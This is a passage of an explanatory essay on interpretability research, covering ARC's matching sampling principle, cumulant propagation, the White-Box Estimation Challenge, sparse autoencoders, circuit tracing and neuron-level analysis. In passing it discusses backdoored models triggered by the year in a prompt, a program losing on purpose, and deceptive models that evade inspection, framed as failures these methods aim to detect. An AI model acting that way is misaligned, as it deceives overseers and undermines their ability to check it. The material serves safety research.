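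The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle ka, where k sets how quickly the point moves round as a increases. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at half the angle of their sum, k(a + b)/2 (or directly opposite). The neurons have to double this angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be exactly

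∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

This explanation let the team put an upper limit on the neurons' error for all inputs at once, using a calculation that goes through the neurons rather than the pairs of numbers. In the main network they studied, the limits were between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct value, depending on k. The actual errors, which they found by trying every pair, were only 3% to 5%. The limits are loose because the calculation can't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles that cancel out. The team trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron fitted the basic pattern. They also explained why the networks' scores didn't match an earlier account of the algorithm. Many neurons carry a weaker signal at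 twice their main frequency, which helps when the points for a and b are nearly opposite and their average is close to zero.

Each of these proofs took people a lot of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to produce them automatically and tries it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It uses a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

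error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from that layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 59. For the whole story-writing model, the limits are too loose to guarantee anything, although they give some information about individual layers.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of a neuron's input from all features. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this to 60%, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. That should make future proofs easier, but it hasn't yet produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also describes work by Wilson Wu and colleagues on small networks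 that learned group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. For those networks, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

### Is the standard too strict?

Someone mainly interested in safety might reply that these standards are unnecessary. As with the model that writes insecure code, an inspector can reject a network for one dangerous connection without predicting its accuracy to the nearest percentage point or accounting for every bit of its training.

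ARC accepts part of this and has given up on proofs for large networks. It describes its work as aimed more at applications, such as estimating the probability of rare events, than at understanding for its own sake. Partial success could be useful for those applications. Tiny networks may also be unusually hard to explain for their size. When Keane disabled parts of the 432-parameter model, accuracy almost always fell sharply, so he could safely ignore very little of it. In a large model, many parts may be irrelevant to an inspector's question.

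The reply is convincing when the goal is to find a dangerous mechanism, but much less so when the goal is to show that there isn't one. To show that, the inspector needs a limit on what the unexplained parts can do. The explanation of the 432-parameter model covers five of its 16 neurons. It partly explains how the model succeeds but not why it fails on nearly one list in 20, which matters because safety questions are usually about failures.

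Matching random sampling is also a modest requirement for a network this small. Running the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random lists estimates its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation that can't do as well with the same amount of computation probably leaves out something that affects the model's behaviour.

However, an explanation could be worse than sampling at estimating average accuracy and still be more useful in other ways. The models that find the largest of 20 numbers are right about 99.5% of the time according to sampling, while the proof guarantees only 88.4%. But the proof identifies groups of lists on which the model is certain to be right, no matter how people choose the inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 11.6%, about 10^35 lists. The model gets most of those right too, but an attacker could choose inputs only from that group,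 and the proof would then offer no protection.

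## Can analysis of the weights predict behaviour better than sampling inputs?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) open challenge about the 432-parameter model is one case of a broader claim. ARC suspects that, given the right explanation, an algorithm could do as well as random sampling on any network, using the same amount of compute. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the *matching sampling principle*. It is the most precise form of the claim that a finite list of weights is enough to make a network's mechanisms checkable, because it limits the explanation's length to a fixed multiple of the number of parameters.

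ARC is mainly interested in rare catastrophes. It imagines a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe, and a developer could train the model to reduce it. But if catastrophes are rare enough, sampling is unlikely to find one.

Knowing how the model and the detector work could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18, and a tester would need about 10^18 runs to see one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure the probability of each separately and multiply the results. ARC estimates that this would take about three million runs. The result would be rough, since a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a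 one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million runs for each condition, each measurement would have an error of about 10%, and the total number of runs would still be billions of times smaller than for sampling catastrophes directly.

The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. No feasible number of samples could confirm this, so the evidence has to come from the model's structure. If all three conditions had a common cause, such as a check for the year in the prompt, they might hold together for one input in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

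### What the principle requires

A tester can estimate a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs.

According to the principle, every architecture has an *estimator*, a program that takes in the network's parameters, an explanation of them, a question and a value of ε. For any parameters, there is some explanation with which the estimator meets four conditions at every ε:

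1. The explanation is no longer than a constant times the list of parameters.
2. The estimator takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
3. Its squared error, averaged over questions, is at most ε² times the average variance, as it would be for sampling.
4. It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The first condition is the finiteness claim. ARC reasons that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more structure than would fit in a description of its own size. A short explanation is also easier to update during training.

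If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the network's input into two parts and requiring the estimator to find the average output over the second part for a random choice of the first. The first part might be the opening of a prompt and the second part the rest. An opening of 100 bits has 2^100 possible values, which is too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list an answer for each.

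The third condition uses an average over questions because some questions are too hard. If a network works as an interpreter, its input could begin with a program. The explanation has to be ready before the program is given, so it can't describe how the hardest programs behave.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2^n, because it has established only those 100 outputs. It can return 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the other outputs should be 1 too. This rule is appropriate for judging a model that writes secure code in every test dated 2023, since those tests give no reason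 to expect the same in 2024.

### Guessing well without samples

Such a strict estimator can sometimes do at least as well as sampling. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Suppose each whole number up to 2^30 has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average value.

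A mechanistic estimator that has no reason to favour either sign starts with an estimate of 0. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average will typically be within about 1/32,768 of 0. A sampler would need about a billion samples to be as accurate, which is about as much work as checking every number.

The guess could be badly wrong if the values follow a pattern that nobody has noticed, as Winer accepts. ARC claims that whenever such a guess fails, some further argument would correct it, and the explanation can include that argument.

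For example, a circuit computes (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where each input is independently true with probability 1/2. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so an estimator that treats the brackets as independent gives the whole expression a probability of 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. An explanation that records the shared input fixes the error.

Some facts have no such reason behind them. ARC describes a circuit with 100 inputs, only ten of which affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 about 49% of the time because 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten inputs happen to give 1. The explanation can identify the ten inputs, but the estimator still has to run the combinations to find the 49%. If it has time to run only 512 of them, it will be only slightly more accurate than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that, in general, an estimator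 can match sampling. It expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

The distinction matters for rare failures, because an estimator has to do better than the principle requires to be useful for safety. If a failure has a small probability p, the variance of the detector's output is also about p, so the third condition allows a squared error of ε²p. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below ε². With a budget of a million runs, the estimator could therefore return 0 for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and still match sampling.

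### An explanation that nobody has to read

Olah's argument assumed that people could learn to understand a network's parameters. ARC doesn't assume this, because it expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for people to follow in full. Only the estimator would need to be able to use the explanation, which would be in a formal language and might be as long as the list of weights and just as hard to read.

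When an estimator uses the explanation, human reading speed no longer matters, but the inspector gets predictions rather than a description of the network. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, someone asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Someone replying on ARC's behalf said that it would let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. It would not teach anyone the rules of chess or report that the program had stopped trying to win. But if the program habitually lost on purpose in certain positions, the predicted chance of winning would be lower there.

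An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". It requires every training procedure to have a corresponding explaining procedure that is given the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces the explanation as training produces the weights. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small burden compared with a catastrophe it could help avoid.

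The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose a training procedure tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The explaining procedure can record that this happened, but it has no short way to prove that the average is unusual. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify. That would mean giving the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the number of parameters, which could be a trillion for a large language model.

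### Must there be an explanation?

Many mathematicians expect that a very surprising pattern always has a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a version for circuits, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, which is precise enough to prove or refute.

A reversible circuit on 3n bits rearranges the strings of 3n bits, so no two inputs give the same output. The circuit is special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and under a random rearrangement each has a 1/1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. About 1,000 of them should therefore do so. The chance that none do is around 10^-445, so if a circuit of this size is special, that is almost certainly not a coincidence.

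The conjecture is that some fast program can check explanations of why circuits are special. Every special circuit has a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts, while for 99% of random circuits it accepts no explanation at all. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and length grow no faster than some power of the circuit's size.)

This is a weaker requirement than a proof. A short proof for every special circuit would have to rule out an exponential number of inputs, and the logic puzzles suggest that such proofs don't always exist. The checking program can avoid this difficulty because it is allowed to be wrong about 1% of random circuits. An explanation only has to be good evidence that the circuit has an unusual structure.

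One objection to building a safety method on the conjecture is that, even if it is true, an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. As Winer points out, most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. A scrambled network would still have an explanation, such as the original network and the steps that scrambled it, but an inspector with only the final weights couldn't recover it.

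ARC's answer is to watch training and record each structure as it forms. That gives up part of the original argument, because an inspector now needs a record of how the weights formed as well as the weights themselves, and an outsider who downloads a model usually doesn't have that record.

Another objection is that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training text, and analysts have to accept that as a plain fact. But if they can accept plain facts, they might also accept "this model tells the truth" as one, and so fail to detect a deceptive model.

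Winer replies that the estimator should deduce everything about the model but may learn about its inputs from samples, since nobody can deduce facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. A model's parameters, unlike its training data, may have come from a process that rewards fooling people. This distinction between model and inputs is clear in principle, but ARC has spent very little time on the details. They could be difficult for a model that searches the web or uses other programs, because its behaviour then depends partly on things outside it.

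An automatic search for explanations of a model's training performance could also miss a mechanism for deceiving people, because such a mechanism might contribute almost nothing to that performance. Requiring one explanation to work for many questions helps somewhat. But the third condition averages over questions, so an explanation could still pass if it omitted a mechanism that matters for very few of them.

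### Cumulant propagation

ARC doesn't have an estimator that works for every network. Its most successful method so far, *cumulant propagation*, takes a description of all the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. Verifiers do something similar with ranges of values, but cumulant propagation tracks statistics called *cumulants*. These include each neuron's mean and variance, the covariance of each pair of neurons (how far they rise and fall together), and similar statistics for larger groups. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order. Third-order and higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

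A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how it works:

u = ReLU(x)
v = ReLU(−x)
y = ReLU(u − v)

Suppose x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the average of y?

The mean of u is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of u² is ½, because u² equals x² half the time and is 0 otherwise. The variance of u is therefore ½ − 0.399² ≈ 0.341, and v has the same mean and variance. The next step needs the variance of u − v:

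Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2Cov(u, v)

Ignoring the covariance gives a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is σ/√(2π). Here σ = √0.682 ≈ 0.826, so the estimate for y is 0.329.

But u and v are never both positive, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² ≈ −0.159. Including this covariance raises the variance of u − v to 0.682 + 0.318 = 1 and the estimate to 0.399, which is exactly right because u − v equals x. The first estimate was about 17% too low because it treated u and v as independent.

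Covariances are not always enough. If the last line is y = ReLU(u + v) instead, then u + v is the absolute value of x, which has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363. It is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the true average of y is also 0.798. But a normal distribution with that mean and variance is negative about 9% of the time, so assuming normality gives an estimate of 0.824. A correction based on the third-order cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, brings the estimate down to 0.802.

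In a larger network, the method alternates between calculating exactly how multiplying by a grid of weights changes the cumulants and approximating the effect of each ReLU. The approximation uses a polynomial that is most accurate where the neuron's values are most likely to be. After the last layer, the method reads off the mean of each output without having run the network on any input.

The main choice is the highest order of cumulant to track. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, counting every ordering of the neurons separately. Tracking higher orders usually gives better estimates but takes more computation.

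### Wide networks with random weights

ARC tested the method on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the researchers choose every weight at random, give the algorithm those particular weights, and use it to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

They proved that in a network whose layers all have n neurons, their best algorithm reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n. The theorem covers networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and it requires ε to be no larger than about 1/n. It describes what happens as networks become wider, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement at any particular width.

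In a wide random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so approximating it roughly adds little error. But a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither does the error from approximating it. The algorithm therefore uses a separate, more accurate calculation for statistics that involve the same neuron more than once. When the researchers removed this and a related adjustment, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

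They also ran experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. To find the right answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and in some cases the algorithm matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computing. Its advantage held across computing budgets that differed by a factor of ten million.

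These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

A network of this kind with four hidden layers has about 328,000 parameters, over 700 times as many as the recurrent model that ARC couldn't explain. The difficulty with that model was therefore not its number of parameters. Random weights are easier to analyse because they have no learned structure, and in a wide layer the effects of individual weights tend to average out.

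### Rare events

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the unit's average output is the probability that its input is above 3. They compared their algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of compute, which allowed 5,695 runs.

When the probability is below one in 5,695, estimating it from 5,695 samples gives a larger squared error, on average, than always guessing 0. Usually the sample contains no cases, so the estimate is 0. Occasionally it contains one, so the estimate is 1/5,695, which is far too high.

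The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to around one in 57 million. Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 57 million would take more than 170 million runs without a failure. But that bound holds for any network, whereas the algorithm's estimate has no guarantee for a particular network and has been accurate only on random ones.

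ARC had less success with trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, which summarises a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling, but the most sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs did better still. These included importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias. ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

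### Depth and training

Cumulant propagation gets worse as networks get deeper, because each layer's approximations feed into the next. In networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width, and K is the highest order tracked. If so, a deeper network needs to be proportionally wider for the same accuracy. Nobody has shown how to match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the allowed error keeps shrinking.

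Training causes a bigger problem, because the method assumes that a layer's activations are close to normally distributed and that low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from normal. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants may matter a great deal. An algorithm that stops at third order would miss them, and one that tracked every cumulant of a much higher order would be far too slow. ARC suspects that the explanation could identify which ones to track, and that a program could update this list after each training step. It expects this update to be much harder than handling random networks, and compares the two to the inductive step and base case of a proof by induction.

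So far there have been only small steps in this direction. The researchers used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. ARC also reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. The 432-parameter model, however, is a trained recurrent network, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even when their weights are random, because using the same weights at every step makes interesting structure much more likely to arise by chance.

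### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve on its methods. ARC said that its algorithms break down as networks get deeper and that it was very confident that large improvements were possible. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling completely.

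AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, ran the competition. Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and had to estimate the average activation of every neuron in the final layer. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with any share below half counted as half. This makes it fair to compare entries that use different amounts of compute, because the mean squared error of sampling halves when the number of runs doubles.

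The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. This fits ARC's account of cumulant propagation's weakness. If the conjecture about (L/n)^K is right, the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in these networks and 1/64 in the networks with four hidden layers where cumulant propagation did well.

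Some of these variations are much better than plain random sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same set of spaced inputs. Their spacing makes the average exactly right for any polynomial of degree five or less on a sphere, so irregularities in a random sample no longer add error. On 50 public test networks, the entry's error was about 2.7 times lower than that of a random-sampling reference. Its score, which also counts the computing it saved, was 4.2 times better. The entry chooses its inputs without using the weights, so this improvement didn't come from understanding the networks.

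Other entries may have made more use of the weights, but the public record is incomplete. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the contestants' write-ups with help from a language model, but such a survey can cover only the methods people chose to describe and may leave out strong entries. The public scores were also provisional, because AIcrowd was still re-running Phase 1 entries on private networks when Phase 2 began.

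For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This returned the depth-to-width ratio to 1/64, though AIcrowd still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. The budget of about 2.2 × 10^12 operations per network allowed roughly 65,000 ordinary runs, much as in Phase 1. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and the final ranking depends on a re-run with new networks.

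Phase 1 shows that good sampling can beat the published analytic methods on deep enough networks, even ones with no learned structure. The matching sampling principle could still hold, because it is about the best possible estimator, not the best one written so far. But large language models are both deep and trained, so ARC's approach has to overcome the difficulties of both depth and learned structure.

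### Learned structure and unstructured detail

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he could give a model randomly generated maths problems and measure how often it solves them, but has no way to deduce that rate from how the model works. He thinks it very likely that an explanation exists, but gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

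A commenter asked how detailed an explanation ARC was aiming for. A reply written for ARC said that it wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding, and that it would handle larger models by using more compute, without ever discarding detail. A footnote qualifies this by saying that ARC wants to capture all of a model's learned structure, but thinks the model's behaviour also contains an exponential amount of *unstructured* detail. For that detail, it wants algorithms whose approximations keep improving as they use more compute.

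Only ten of the circuit's 100 inputs matter. This is structure, and an explanation can state it briefly. Which of the 1,024 combinations of those ten inputs give 1 is unstructured detail. The estimator can check as many combinations as it has time for and assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. A random network is an extreme case because it has no learned structure, and tracking cumulants of higher orders gives an increasingly accurate description of its behaviour.

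This gives covering a network's mechanisms a more exact meaning. The learned structure has to fit into the parameters, so a complete explanation of it could be about as long as the weights. ARC doesn't propose to list what the network does on every input, and the matching sampling principle doesn't require it.

For safety, it matters whether a failure comes from learned structure or from chance. A trigger that training has built into a model is learned structure, so a complete explanation should include it. But a model might also fail on a few strange prompts for no particular reason, just as the circuit happens to give 1 for some combinations. An estimator could include such failures in an overall probability without identifying any of the prompts. That might be enough if people only came across those prompts by accident, but it wouldn't rule out an attack, which needs only one such prompt.

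ARC's training plan tries to account for attackers by adjusting the distribution of inputs to make catastrophes more likely while adjusting the model to make them less likely. Nobody can sample from some of the distributions that matter, such as prompts that contain the prime factors of a number too large to factor. A mechanistic estimator would need only a description of the distribution, so in principle it could detect that the model misbehaves on such prompts even if nobody can write one.

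## How much of a large language model has been explained?

ARC's methods don't yet work on trained language models. Most researchers who study those models try to describe their parts in words. They often report progress as percentages, but these measure different things, such as how closely a description reproduces a model's activations or how many neurons have a single function. Nobody has a figure for the share of a large model's learned computation that people have correctly explained.

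### Rewriting activations as features

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which adds its results to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. If features are in superposition, a single number in this list means little, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used. Its first half calculates how active each feature is:

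fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ · x means multiplying each number in x by a weight and adding up the results. The second half rebuilds the list from the active features, each of which has its own direction, dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record its activations, and adjust the autoencoder to make the following as small as possible on average:

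‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Templeton and colleagues admit that they don't know the right balance, because neither term measures whether people can interpret the features, which is their goal.

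Suppose a layer has two activations, and the autoencoder has three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let each wᵢ equal dᵢ, and let all the biases be 0. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The autoencoder computes feature activations of 2, 0 and 0 and reconstructs x perfectly.

If the first two features are both present with strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73). The autoencoder now gives each an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), which is half of x. By the usual measure, which squares the errors, this reconstruction still explains 75% of x.

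### Twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model in 2024. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In the largest, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. That left about twelve million, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

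Some of these features passed demanding tests. One is active when a piece of code adds two numbers. It is also active on a function that only calls an addition function, but not on one that calls a multiplication function. The researchers gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and set this feature to five times its usual maximum. The model then output 3, with an explanation that the program computes a sum.

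But the list was far from complete. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Since variance is a squared quantity, the typical error could still be up to 59% as large as the typical variation in the activations (the square root of 0.35 is about 0.59). The model could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

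Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up. An autoencoder's list of features, called a dictionary, had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The model might still represent a rarer concept by combining several common ones, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

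Templeton and colleagues thought the number of features they had found was probably orders of magnitude below the total, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing than training the model had.

A complete count is also hard to define. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. If features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, there is no fixed total from which to calculate the share found.

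Researchers can also measure what is missing by putting the reconstruction back into the model and seeing how much worse it becomes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Researchers often reported this damage as a small rise in *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Bushnaq argued that a small rise can cancel the gains from a lot of training, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the last. Tracing a circuit can require autoencoders at several layers at once, which may do more damage.

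### Tracing an answer through the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features doesn't do. The method draws a separate *attribution graph* for each prompt.

1. Researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an autoencoder, it has a long list of features of which few are active at once. But its features read the input to a layer's neurons and predict what the neurons in that layer and all later layers will add to the residual stream.
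2. They run the original model on a prompt and record where its attention layers looked. They hold this fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. With these fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is a simple multiplication.
3. At every layer they add back the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the neurons' true output. The graph shows each difference as an *error node*. With these corrections, the simplified model gives the same answer as the original on that prompt.
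4. They calculate the direct effect of every input token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. They change some features by hand and check whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and the direction it writes to overlaps by 0.5 with the direction that a later feature reads. Its direct effect on the later feature is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the only other input is 0.5 from an error node, which corrects the total without explaining the difference, the graph accounts for 1.5 of the later feature's total input of 2, or three quarters.

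Holding the attention fixed also limits the graph, which can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word.

Without error nodes, the transcoder alone has to replace all of the model's neurons. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a share of the prompts they chose, not the share of the model that has been explained, and even a successful graph simplifies what happened in the model.

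A graph can also match a model's behaviour but misdescribe how the model works. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful description needs two features, one for each step. But a cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs with one feature that detects "Dallas" and writes both "Texas" and "Austin". Training penalises active features, so it may favour the single feature. Someone reading the graph would conclude that the model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and would wrongly expect the answer to stay the same if "California" replaced "Texas" between the two layers.

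*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this failure in a toy model built from logical operations, whose true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders with and without cross-layer connections sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs explain activations on sampled text, so neither method by itself makes use of the model's finite number of weights.

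### Going back to neurons

Unlike features, neurons come in a known, finite number. Researchers mostly gave up on them because individual neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues compared randomly chosen neurons with randomly chosen features and found the features much easier to interpret. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up too early.

One of the critics is Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the InceptionV1 circuits that made superposition the standard explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he says he now thinks he and Olah misread those circuits. Their main example was a car feature that seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination. He blames InceptionV1's messier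 layers on its architecture. He found that in a network with the same size and training data but ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also argues that many neurons in language models seem to respond to unrelated things only because they started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. A neuron in these models can have a positive or negative activation, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or *poles*, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. They did not yet understand about 2–4%. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are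 included.

If these estimates are roughly right, the remaining 2–4% is still a large number of poles. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the remainder would be 40,000 to 80,000.

Cammarata and others at Goodfire, an interpretability company, followed the essay with experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its groups of neurons ("experts"). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

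They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. To test a description, they gave it to another model, which used it to distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a second test, they removed a neuron and substituted the activations that a model predicted from its description, concentrating on places where the neuron fires strongly. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

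These results are much better than those of 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. But if a neuron rarely fires, a judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it says the neuron fired. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in six would be right.

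Research at Anthropic suggests that a neuron's effect is often simpler than what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model recall both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts.

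A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tests whether the Goodfire result holds for other models. It measures how many neurons a model has to keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

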